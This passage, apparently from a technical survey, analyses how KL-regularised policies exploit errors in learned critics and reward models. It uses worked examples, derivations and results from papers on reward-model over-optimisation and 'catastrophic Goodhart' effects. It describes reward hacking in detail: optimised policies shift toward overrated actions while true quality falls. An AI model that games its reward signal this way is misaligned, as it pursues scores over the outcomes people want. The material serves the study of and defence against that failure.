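| 5 | 11,013 | 0.987 | 10 | 12.5 | 6.70 |
| 10 | 243 million | 0.9999 | 20 | 50 | 16.0 |

When βε is small, doubling β doubles the largest possible total variation and quadruples the largest possible KL divergence. When βε is large, neither measure grows exponentially, and the largest possible KL divergence is close to 2βε − log(2βε) − 1, so the lemma's simpler bound of 2βε is not far off.

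A high β is still risky. At βε = 2, the critic's errors can move three-quarters of the policy's probability to different actions. Dong and colleagues conclude from their lemma that no single β can both exploit an accurate critic and protect against an inaccurate one. An upper limit that grows with β cannot establish this alone, because the actual change might be much smaller. The two tighter limits support the conclusion better, because they also rise with β and some base policies and errors reach them. The trade-off therefore exists in the worst case, but it is much less abrupt than the word "exponential" suggests.

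### Errors that all actions share

An error shared by every action leaves the policy unchanged, but it still increases Lemma 1's bound on total variation. With a shared error of 100 and β = 1, the bound is around 10⁸⁶.

The interval argument avoids this problem because the interval's length depends only on the spread of the errors. In the tighter limits, ε can be half the difference between the highest and lowest errors. Rogers and Steinke point out the equivalent refinement for the exponential mechanism, and Cesar and Rogers include it in their definition.

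In the three-action example, the errors for A, B and C are 0, 0 and 0.6. Half the spread is ε = 0.3, so at β = 10 the limits use βε = 3.

| | Actual change | Tighter limit, half-spread 0.3 | Lemma 1, largest error 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.84 | 0.91 | 81,377 |
| KL divergence | 1.85 | 3.22 (exact worst case) | 12 |

The tighter bound on total variation is close to the actual change because the example is nearly a worst case. One action is overrated relative to all the others, and its probability under the policy rises from small to large.

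Even half the spread can make a real critic look worse than it is, because it depends on the most extreme errors. These are often on actions missing from the data, which the base policy seldom takes. Whether these errors matter depends on how quickly the tilt can make a rare action common.

### Rare actions

The exponential in Lemma 1 correctly describes the change in a rare action's probability. If the correct policy takes an action with probability P, the odds argument limits its new probability to

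P exp(2βε) / (1 − P + P exp(2βε)).

Cohen and Fausti derive an equivalent formula. The probability can grow by nearly the full factor of exp(2βε) when P is tiny, because the denominator is then close to 1, but it can at most double when P is one half.

At βε = 1, the full factor is about 7.4. An action with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.88, an increase of 0.38. An action at 0.001 can rise to 0.0073, which makes it more than seven times as likely but adds only 0.006 to the total variation. At βε = 5, the same rare action can reach 0.96. Its probability grows exponentially in βε while the action is rare, and by the time the growth slows, the action may already have most of the policy's probability.

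Consider a state with one bad action that the base policy takes once in a thousand attempts. Its true value is 0, and every other action is worth 0.5. The critic is wrong by 0.5 about all of them, in the most harmful direction: it gives the bad action 0.5 and the others 0. In the learned tilt, the bad action's share is

0.001 exp(0.5β) / (0.999 + 0.001 exp(0.5β)).

| β | Bad action's share with true values | Its share with the critic | Increase due to the error | Lemma 1's maximum factor, exp(2βε) |
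|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | 0.16% | 2.7 times | 2.7 |
| 5 | 0.008% | 1.2% | 147 times | 148 |
| 10 | 0.0007% | 13% | 19,000 times | 22,000 |
| 13.8 | 0.0001% | 50% | 490,000 times | 980,000 |
| 20 | 0.000005% | 96% | 21 million times | 485 million |

At β = 1 the error has almost no effect on the policy. The total variation is about 0.001, while the tighter bound allows up to 0.24 and the lemma up to 0.86. At β = 20 the policy almost always takes the bad action, and its average true value falls to 0.02.

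At β = 10, tilting by the true values would have made the bad action 148 times rarer than it is under the base policy, while tilting by the critic's values makes it 129 times more common. The product of these two numbers is the factor of about 19,000. Lemma 1 compares the learned policy with the ideal tilt, so it counts both the lost improvement and the new mistakes.

The bad action takes over when its higher score outweighs its rarity. Its log-odds in the learned tilt are 0.5β − log 999, which reach zero at

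β = 2 log 999 ≈ 13.8.

The bad action's share rises gradually, passing 10 per cent at β = 9.4 and 90 per cent at β = 18.2. But designers often try values of β that are about three times apart. The tuned values for QAM on OGBench, for example, are 1, 3, 10 and 30. In this example, those settings would give the bad action shares of 0.16, 0.45, 13 and 99.97 per cent. Someone who raised β from 3 to 10 would see the policy get somewhat worse, and the next step, to 30, would make it choose the bad action almost every time.

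The base policy's low probability for the action gives only limited protection. If the base policy took it once in a million attempts instead of once in a thousand, the halfway point would move from β = 13.8 to 27.6. Each further thousandfold reduction would add 13.8. Only a probability of exactly zero would rule the action out at every β, and Dong and colleagues assume in their proof that the base policy can produce any action. For continuous actions, the protection depends on the total base probability of the region that the critic overrates. A thousand bad actions, each with a base probability of one in a million, have the same effect as the single one in the example if the critic overrates them all equally.

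The size of the error matters more than the rarity because it also determines whether raising β does any harm. If the critic overrates the bad action by ε and underrates the others by ε, the bad action appears better than the others by 2ε − 0.5.

| Error ε | Bad action's apparent advantage | β at which it takes half the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −0.1 | never; its share shrinks as β rises |
| 0.25 | 0 | never; its share stays at 0.1% |
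| 0.30 | 0.1 | 69 |
| 0.40 | 0.3 | 23 |
| 0.50 | 0.5 | 13.8 |

When ε is below 0.25, half the true gap between the actions, the critic still ranks them correctly and a higher β makes the bad action rarer. The policy still differs from the ideal tilt, so the difference in Lemma 1 is not zero. When ε is just above 0.25, the bad action dominates only at a very high β. An error that is harmless in a state where one action is clearly best can therefore be damaging in a state where the good and bad actions are nearly equal in value.

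## How temperature sets the gain and the loss in true value

Raising β raises the critic's average score for the policy's actions, unless all the scores are equal. The average true value of those actions may rise, level off or fall, depending on how the critic's errors relate to the true values.

### What a small increase in β does

Write Q for an action's true value, Q̂ = Q + δ for the critic's estimate, where δ is the error, and π_β for the policy tilted by Q̂. Differentiating its probabilities gives

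dπ_β(a)/dβ = π_β(a) (Q̂(a) − E_β[Q̂]),

where E_β is the average under π_β. Actions with above-average scores gain probability and the others lose it. To find how the average of any other quantity changes, multiply it by this rate and sum over the actions. The result is the quantity's covariance with the critic's score:

dE_β[Q̂]/dβ = Var_β(Q̂)

dE_β[Q]/dβ = Cov_β(Q, Q̂) = Var_β(Q) + Cov_β(Q, δ).

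The average score never falls, because a variance cannot be negative. The average true value falls when the critic overrates bad actions relative to good ones so strongly that the last term outweighs the variance of the true values.

The divergence from the base policy has a similar formula. The logarithm of π_β(a)/π₀(a) is βQ̂(a) − log Z, so

KL(π_β‖π₀) = βE_β[Q̂] − log Z.

The derivative of log Z is E_β[Q̂], which cancels one of the two terms in the derivative of βE_β[Q̂] and leaves β Var_β(Q̂) as the rate at which divergence grows with β. Dong and colleagues prove this in their Proposition 2 for any critic with bounded values. Dividing the growth rate of estimated value by that of divergence shows that one more unit of divergence raises estimated value by about 1/β. The same small gain in estimated value therefore takes ten times as much added divergence at β = 10 as at β = 1.

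The three-action example, in which the critic rates action C at 0.8 and its true value is 0.2, goes through all the stages.

| β | Critic's average | True average | KL from base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 1.69 |

At first the policy improves, because the critic correctly rates B above A. Past β ≈ 3, B loses probability to the overrated action C faster than it gains probability from A. By β ≈ 6 the average true value has returned to its starting level, although the critic's average estimate has almost doubled.

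### Independent errors inflate the estimate without lowering the true value

Suppose that under the base policy the true values follow a bell curve with variance s², and the errors follow an independent bell curve with mean zero and variance σ². Multiplying a bell curve of variance v by exp(βx) moves its centre up by βv and leaves its width unchanged. The tilt therefore has three effects:

- the average estimate rises by β(s² + σ²);
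- the average true value rises by βs²;
- the KL divergence from the base policy becomes β²(s² + σ²)/2.

The last result follows from Proposition 2, because the variance of the estimates stays at s² + σ² for every β. With s = 0.1, σ = 0.2 and β = 10, the estimate rises by 0.5 and the true value by 0.1, at a divergence of 2.5. Four-fifths of the apparent gain is error, but the true value keeps rising as β increases.

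The true gain, βs², does not contain σ at all. At a fixed β the noisy critic produces exactly the improvement that a perfect one would, and the noise only makes the policy move further to get it. Under a KL budget κ the noise does reduce the gain, to

s²√(2κ/(s² + σ²)).

With a budget of 0.5, a perfect critic would add 0.1 to the true value, and the noisy one adds 0.045. This depends little on the assumption of normal distributions. The weight exp(βQ̂) is the product of exp(βQ) and exp(βδ), and if the errors are independent of the true values, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of true values. So a critic that greatly overestimates its own policy's return may be doing no harm, and the true value falls only if the errors depend on the true values.

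### Errors that depend on the action's quality

A critic trained on competent behaviour is trained on few bad actions, so it may be least accurate about those. Suppose 99 per cent of the base policy's actions are familiar, with a true value of 1 that the critic estimates exactly. The other 1 per cent are unfamiliar, with a true value of 0, and the critic's errors on them are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5.

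| β | Share of unfamiliar actions | Critic's average | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.15% | 1.00 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 11% | 1.16 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 80% | 2.61 | 0.20 |
| 15 | 99.98% | 3.75 | 0.0002 |

The familiar group's weight grows as exp(β), while the unfamiliar group's grows as exp(β²/8), because a stronger tilt picks out ever larger errors. The unfamiliar group's weight therefore overtakes the familiar group's, at β ≈ 11.3. The table somewhat overstates the speed of the collapse, because at β = 12 the average unfamiliar action has an error of 3, or six standard deviations, and a real critic may have no error that large. But the highest of a million independent errors averages 4.86 standard deviations, or about 2.4 here, which is still enough for an unfamiliar action to outscore a familiar one.

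*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a related counterexample. True values follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The critic's errors have mean zero and standard deviation 2 for actions with true values between −1 and 1, and it makes no errors about the rest. Suppose we keep only actions that score above a threshold. If the errors were independent of true value, the average true value of the kept actions would increase without limit as we raised the threshold. Here it stays bounded, so selecting harder eventually stops helping, because a mediocre action with a large positive error is far more common than an excellent action. The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1, because the mediocre actions worth nearly 1 need the smallest errors to pass the threshold.

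### The cost of using the wrong critic

The covariance formula describes how the true value changes with β. A separate question is how much a wrong critic costs at a given β, compared with a perfect one. For any policy π, let

J(π) = E_π[Q] − KL(π‖π₀)/β

be its true value minus the price of its divergence. Call the tilt by the true values the ideal policy, and the tilt by the critic's values the learned policy. The identity that proved the tilt optimal also says that every policy's J falls short of the best possible by its divergence from the ideal policy, divided by β. Therefore

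J(ideal) − J(learned) = KL(learned‖ideal)/β.

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, derives the same equation and calls the left side the KL-regularised regret. The equation is exact for errors of any size. In the three-action example at β = 10, the ideal policy scores J = 0.39 and the learned policy scores 0.07. The difference, 0.32, is a tenth of the divergence of 3.21 between them.

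If no error exceeds ε in either direction, the earlier limits of β²ε²/2 and 2βε apply to this divergence too, because swapping the two policies only reverses the sign of the errors. Dividing both limits by β gives

loss ≤ the smaller of βε²/2 and 2ε.

The first limit is the lower one while βε is below 4. In that range, doubling β doubles the largest possible loss, and halving the error divides it by four. Once βε exceeds 4, raising β further does not change the limit on the loss. As before, ε can be half the spread of the errors.

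These limits are much more reassuring than Lemma 1's bound on total variation. At β = 10 and ε = 0.055, where that bound stops being useful, the loss in true value is at most 0.015. In the large ant maze, where every step carries a penalty of 1, that is about 1.5 per cent of the penalty for one step.

The true value itself also has a floor:

E_learned[Q] ≥ E_learned[Q̂] − ε ≥ E_base[Q̂] − ε ≥ E_base[Q] − 2ε.

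The outer steps hold because no error exceeds ε, and the middle step holds because tilting never lowers the average score. So in a single decision, a critic accurate to within 0.01 about every action can make the policy at most 0.02 worse than the base policy, even if the policy always takes the top-rated action. The loss relative to the base policy is also at most βε²/2, because J(learned) cannot fall below the base policy's value by more than that.

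Uniformly small errors therefore cannot cause a collapse in one decision. In the rare-action example, the fall in the policy's value from about 0.5 to 0.02 required errors as large as the gap between the good and bad actions. But the condition is demanding, because errors must be small for every action the base policy could take, including those missing from the data.

### Small losses over many decisions

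A robot makes hundreds of decisions in an episode, and a small loss in each can add up. Suppose the critic's estimate of the base policy's value is accurate to within ε in every state. Using the tilted policy for one step and the base policy afterwards loses at most 2ε. Using it for a second step loses at most another 2γε, and so on, so the total is at most

2ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2ε/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.995, which Dong and colleagues use for most tasks, the loss can be 200 times the loss from a single decision. An error of 0.01 can produce a loss of 4. In the humanoid mazes they use γ = 0.999, which raises the factor to 1,000.

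These figures are a little lower because episodes end. Over the 500 steps of a Robomimic episode, the factor is 184 instead of 200. The manipulation policies also choose five steps of movement at a time, so each episode has only 100 decisions and the factor falls to about 37.

Bootstrapping can multiply the loss, because errors in the training targets also add up in the critic. At γ = 0.995, an error of 0.001 in every target can become ε = 0.2. A loss of 2ε in every decision then adds up to as much as 80, in a maze where values run from −200 to 0. A low β limits this loss. At β = 1, the loss per decision is at most βε²/2 = 0.02, and the total is at most 4. At β = 10, the total can reach 40.

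These totals all assume that every error points in the most harmful direction at every step, which is unlikely. They show that small errors could accumulate into a collapse, but not that this happened in any particular experiment.

### How quickly more data reduces the loss

Because the loss depends on the square of the error when βε is small, a KL penalty can also reduce the amount of data a designer needs. An estimate based on n noisy rewards typically has an error proportional to 1/√n. Cutting the loss to a tenth therefore takes ten times as much data if the loss is proportional to the squared error, but 100 times as much if it is proportional to the error itself.

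Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, prove this for problems with a single decision, where an action affects only its own reward. When α is small enough, their method needs a number of samples proportional to β/α to bring the loss in J down to α, whereas earlier analyses gave 1/α². They also prove that in the hardest cases any method needs at least the smaller of these two numbers, up to constants and a factor for the complexity of the reward functions. The saving therefore appears only when α is below about 1/β. At β = 30, the target loss must be under about 0.03.

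In the first stage, the method collects data from the base policy, fits a reward function and tilts the base policy by it. In the second, it collects more data from the tilted policy and refits the reward function on all the data. The first stage has to continue until the error ε is below 1/β for every action. After that, the tilted and ideal policies give each action similar probabilities, so the new data cover what the ideal policy would do. The amount of data needed in the first stage grows with β² and with a coverage coefficient, which is large if two reward functions can match on the base policy's usual actions but differ sharply on a rare one. The fast rate therefore applies once βε is below 1, which is also when a wrong critic can do little harm.

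Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026) prove the first rate of this kind for offline Q-learning in problems with many steps, in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*. They consider tabular problems with finitely many states and actions, and episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1. Their guarantee for the simplest version of the algorithm contains the factor exp(βH(H + 1)), which is about 6 × 10⁴⁷ with β = 1 and only ten steps.

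The factor comes from comparing the learned and ideal policies one step at a time. At each step, the ratio of their probabilities is at most exp(2β × the number of steps left), and the proof multiplies these ratios together. Like the exponential in Lemma 1, the factor is part of an upper bound, and the paper does not prove that the algorithm needs that much data. A second version subtracts a penalty from the training targets of actions that are rare in the data. This removes the exponential, and the required data then grow in proportion to β and to H⁷.

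These results all measure the loss relative to the ideal policy at the same β, so one cannot use them to choose β. As Hao and colleagues point out, changing β changes the goal. Setting β near 1/H² would limit the exponential factor, but it would also bring the ideal policy close to the base policy, leaving little to learn. A loss in J also does not always mean a loss in true value. In the bell-curve model with σ larger than s, the learned policy has a lower J than the base policy but a higher true value at every β above zero.

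Kang objects instead that many applications only need to know which response is best, whereas KL-regularised regret also counts errors in the probabilities of all the others. His alternative, "temperature-zero regret", is the true value lost by always choosing the response that the learned reward function ranks first. He proves that the number of comparisons needed to reduce this regret to α grows only as log(1/α), compared with 1/α for the regularised version. The proof assumes that the learner's set of possible reward functions includes the true one and that, under every function in the set, the best response beats the runner-up by a fixed margin.

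Kang's simulation had six actions, and the best was always ahead by at least 0.27. Over 200 repetitions with up to 1,000 comparisons each, an exponential curve fitted the decline in regret better than a 1/n curve (R² of 0.88 versus 0.66). Kang acknowledges that the simulation did not fully meet the margin condition, because the learner could also have fitted a function that rates all the actions equally.

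The result transfers poorly to robots because, when actions vary continuously, the best action has neighbours that are almost as good, so no margin separates it from the rest. Always taking the top-rated action is also the limit of infinite β, where a policy has the least protection from an action the critic overrates.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty discourages a policy from taking actions that are rare under the base policy. With some distributions of error, however, a policy can get a very high score with almost no penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove this for heavy-tailed scores, meaning that the probability of a score above x shrinks more slowly than exp(−tx) for every positive t. For any such distribution with a finite average, there are policies with an average score as high as one likes and a divergence from the base policy as low as one likes.

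Their construction raises the total probability of scores above a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. Those actions score at least t, so they add at least about c to the average. Suppose the base policy's chance of a score above t is 1/t³, and take c = 1. With t = 100, the chance rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, at a divergence of 0.08. With t = 10,000, it rises from one in a trillion to one in ten thousand, at a divergence of only 0.002. The average score rises by about 1.5 in both cases. If the base policy's scores followed a bell curve instead, raising the average by one standard deviation would require a divergence of at least 0.5.

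If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values are not, the score can grow without limit while the true value stays at the base policy's level. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The exponential tilt does not exist in this case, because Z is infinite for every β above zero. A real critic's outputs are finite, so its tilt exists, but a few extreme scores can dominate it.

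Light-tailed errors are safer than heavy-tailed ones. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true values, and the true values have no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit as the penalty shrinks. This extends the bell-curve model to a much wider class of distributions.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two reward models for language models. The larger model's scores on 16,000 responses from a chat model were close to a bell curve. A search for strings of text with extreme scores found none worth exploiting. Using the best string 1 per cent of the time would require a divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered only a small part of the possible text, and its results are not evidence about critics for robots. Policies trained on reward models of this type do lose true quality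 when optimised too far, and Kwa and colleagues think the likely cause is dependence between the errors and the true values.

### Poor coverage and the chi-squared penalty

Light-tailed errors can still do damage if the data hardly cover the actions they affect. Suppose the critic is right about every action except one, which it overrates by 0.5 and which the base policy takes once in a thousand attempts. The root-mean-square error over the base policy's actions is only 0.016, but a policy that always takes the overrated action has an error of 0.5. Its KL divergence from the base policy is log 1,000, or 6.9, which is a poor guide to the 32-fold increase in error.

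Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL divergence is too weak a penalty for this reason, and recommend the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(π‖π₀) = ½ Σₐ π₀(a) (π(a)/π₀(a) − 1)².

The χ² divergence depends on the square of the probability ratio instead of its logarithm. For the policy that always takes the overrated action, it is about 500. It also bounds the critic's error: by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error under π is at most √(1 + 2χ²) times the root-mean-square error under π₀. In the example that factor is √1,000 ≈ 32, and the average error under the policy equals the bound.

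Replacing the KL term in the objective with chi-squared, at the same price of 1/β, changes the best policy to

π(a) = π₀(a) (1 + β(Q̂(a) − E_base[Q̂])),

as long as none of these probabilities is negative. Actions with sufficiently low scores get a probability of zero, and the constant then changes to keep the total at one. An action's probability now grows in proportion to its score, not exponentially. If scores range from 0 to 1 and β = 10, no action can become more than 11 times as likely as before, compared with about 22,000 times under a KL penalty. Huang and colleagues combine the two divergences, for technical reasons, and get the same kind of cap up to a constant.

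In the rare-action example, the critic gives the bad action 0.5 and all the others 0. At β = 20, the KL-penalised policy takes the bad action 96 per cent of the time, compared with 1.1 per cent for the chi-squared version. The bad action's share reaches half at a β of about 1,000 under the chi-squared penalty, compared with 13.8 under KL. The chi-squared penalty also blocks the heavy-tail construction whenever the scores have a finite variance. Raising the chance of a score above 100 from one in a million to one in a hundred gives a chi-squared penalty of 50, compared with 0.08 under KL, and the chi-squared penalty rises with the threshold.

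Huang and colleagues prove that their method, which learns from a fixed set of human preferences, does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, whereas methods with only a KL penalty generally need data that cover every policy they might choose. The guarantee is for the true reward without any penalty. The required data grow as 1/α², which is not a fast rate, and the best version of the guarantee requires a value of β that depends on unknown quantities.

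The cap restrains rare good actions as much as rare bad ones. If the action in the example had really been worth 0.5, the chi-squared policy at β = 20 would still have taken it only 1.1 per cent of the time. This matters little where the base policy already does well, but most OGBench tasks require behaviour that the base policy seldom produces. A designer can raise β to allow such behaviour, but this weakens the protection against rare bad actions.

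Both penalties so far compare the policies' action probabilities one state at a time. Small differences in each state can still lead a robot into situations that the base policy never reaches. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore applies the chi-squared penalty to the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each combination of state and action. The paper proves that optimising a flawed reward with this penalty can guarantee an improvement in the true one. A policy's visit frequencies have no simple formula, so the method trains a second network to tell the two policies' experience apart and estimates the divergence from its output. In several test environments with exploitable rewards, penalising differences in visit frequencies gave a higher true reward than penalising differences in action probabilities. Chi-squared also often gave a higher true reward than KL and was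 less sensitive to the penalty weight.

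## The same effect with reward models for language models

Bootstrapping makes over-optimisation hard to study in robots, because an overrated action also distorts the critic's later training. Language models offer a simpler case. Developers often improve them with a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a finished answer and outputs a single score. To train it, people compare pairs of answers, and the network learns scores r such that the probability of someone preferring answer y to answer y′ is

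1/(1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′)))).

The prompt corresponds to the state and the whole answer to the action. No state follows the answer, so the training target contains no estimate of later reward. Developers also usually freeze the reward model before improving the policy, so an answer overrated by 0.6 stays overrated by that amount. If true quality then falls while the score rises, selection of overrated answers alone can explain it.

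### A gold model in place of human judges

Tracking true quality during optimisation requires ratings of a huge number of answers, which would be expensive to collect from people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They generated 100,000 pairs of answers and labelled the answer with the higher gold score in each pair as better. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. Finally, they optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model, which had no role in the optimisation.

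One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the top-scoring answer out of 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a pothole, which the gold model rated slightly above the sponge. Results for single prompts are this erratic, and only the average over many prompts gives a smooth curve. The pothole's score also shows that the gold model makes mistakes, which this design cannot detect.

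### Best-of-n selection as a temperature

Gao and colleagues optimised against the proxy in two ways. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights, while best-of-n draws n answers from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In best-of-n, n takes the place of β in setting how strongly the method optimises against the proxy.

Let u be the fraction of the base policy's answers that score below a given answer. If there are no ties, the highest of n answers falls below u with probability uⁿ, because all n must do so. Differentiating shows that selection multiplies an answer's base probability by

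n uⁿ⁻¹ = n exp((n − 1) ln u).

This is an exponential tilt with ln u as the score and n − 1 as the inverse temperature. Its KL divergence is the average of ln n + (n − 1) ln u over the selected answers. For those answers ln u averages −1/n, so

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This tilt uses only an answer's rank, so rescaling the scores has no effect on it. The table gives the β at which an ordinary tilt has the same divergence, assuming the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

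| n | KL | Equivalent β | Score gain, ordinary tilt | Score gain, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.67/σ | 1.67σ | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.69/σ | 2.69σ | 2.51σ |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44/σ | 3.44σ | 3.24σ |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 5.06/σ | 5.06σ | 4.86σ |

Going from 10 samples to 1,000 only doubles the equivalent β. For the same divergence, best-of-n gains almost as much score as the tilt, and no policy gains more than the tilt. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) nearly closes the remaining gap by drawing the number of samples from a Poisson distribution. When scores are uniformly distributed, this method's divergence is within 0.007 of that of the tilt with the same average score.

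*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) describes the KL formula as only an upper bound when the same answer can come up more than once. In the three-action example, best-of-30 chooses the overrated action C 96 per cent of the time. The formula gives a divergence of 2.43, above the possible maximum of 2.30, while the actual divergence is 2.08. As n goes from 1 to 4, 10 and 30, the critic's average rises from 0.35 to 0.56, 0.69 and 0.79. The true average rises from 0.29 to 0.36, then falls to 0.30 and 0.21.

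### The two curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. On average it rose and then fell with both methods. With R for the gain in gold score, and a and b for constants fitted separately to each method, the curves are

best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d).

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence at its peak, so it declines more gradually.

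In the bell-curve model from the previous section, when errors are independent of true quality, the true gain is proportional to √KL, which is a straight line in d. The b term bends this line downwards, which requires errors that depend on quality. Gao and colleagues attribute most of this term to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may reward length well past the point where it helps.

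Gao and colleagues chose both formulas because they fitted the data well, rather than deriving them from theory. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tried that formula on methods such as DPO, which train the policy directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality, the formula fitted well, but so did a quadratic in d, which is the best-of-n shape. The evidence that quality rises and then falls is therefore stronger than the evidence for either exact formula.

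Reinforcement learning also uses far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score, partly because some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting the score. In one 2026 experiment, described below, the gold score peaked at a KL of about 100. Best-of-n would need roughly 10⁴⁴ samples to reach that KL. A KL budget tuned for one method therefore shouldn't be used to set the budget for the other.

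### Larger proxies and more data

With the amount of data fixed, larger proxy reward models gave higher gold scores and a smaller b. The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not help, whereas training on 8,000 different ones did. Above about 2,000 comparisons, more data raised the gold score, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the improvement.

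Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Suppose the true rewards of all possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M answers and reveals nothing about the rest. If a fraction p of answers suits any given prompt, the designer can at best pick the top one among about 2pM candidates. A KL budget κ limits the gain separately, to σ√(2κ), so overall

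gain ≤ σ√(2 min(κ, log(1 + 2pM))).

The budget should therefore grow roughly as log(pM), since a larger budget adds risk with no possible gain. This rule gives the budget's growth rate but not its size, because p is unknown. The returns to data are also very small. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit by only 37 per cent.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 99.0 per cent for log M and 80.3 per cent for √M. Replacing best-of-n with the exponential tilt gave nearly the same results. Logarithmic growth clearly fits the data better than a power law, but for the smallest proxy the first two formulas fit too similarly to tell which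 is right. The fit is surprising because a real reward model does learn about answers outside its comparisons. Aouad and colleagues used the gold scores to locate each peak, so a designer without a gold model would do worse.

Developers can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, should add b d log k to the final gold score. In simulations with a gold model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimisation shrank from round to round, though the improvement levelled off after about three rounds. Restarting from the base policy each round was the most reliable approach.

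### Measuring correct answers directly

Some tasks need no gold model because a program can check the answers. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) used school mathematics problems (GSM8K), harder ones (MATH), and mathematics and chemistry questions from the MMLU exam. The table shows how choosing the best of 8,192 answers changed the accuracy of Phi-3-Mini, a small language model.

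| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | −5.6% | +3.3% |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1% | +7.6% | +15.4% |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1% | +25.4% | +41.7% |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +16.2% | +21.7% |

With the weakest reward model, the selected answers to school problems were worse than answers picked at random, by well over the margin of error. Accuracy on MMLU also fell, but only by about its margin of error. With the other three reward models, accuracy rose on every task, even at this very large n. A designer with a good reward model may therefore never reach the declining part of the curve.

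Huang and colleagues also show mathematically why n should be neither too small nor too large. With few samples, the policy may not produce a good answer, and the resulting loss shrinks roughly as 1/n. But best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as likely as it was under the base policy, so the average error of the selected answers can be as large as √n times the root-mean-square error over the base policy's answers. The best n depends on the size of the error and how often the base policy gives good answers, which a designer seldom knows. A version of their method that uses the chi-squared penalty removed the loss on GSM8K but made little difference with the two largest reward models.

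### What a KL penalty adds

Gao and colleagues tried several KL penalties with reinforcement learning and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, so it had the same effect as ending training early. They warned that this might depend on their training settings. However, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states that a stronger penalty does reduce over-optimisation at a given divergence, though the policy may need more steps to reach it.

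Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarise posts, using penalty weights λ of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01. At 0.001 the gold score collapsed. At 0.01 it peaked at a KL of about 100 and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. By the end, the proxy was little better than chance at ranking the policy's answers. According to the gold model, the final policy still beat human-written summaries 21 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for the base policy. On a set of general instructions, two other models ended below their starting points after ordinary reinforcement learning, falling from 38 to 27 per cent and from 48 to 42 per cent.

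Ono and colleagues then gave less weight to answers for which a slight change to the reward model would reverse the direction of the update. At λ = 0.01, this raised the summarisation win rate to 60 per cent. It did not prevent the collapse at λ = 0.001, so the method still needed a KL penalty.

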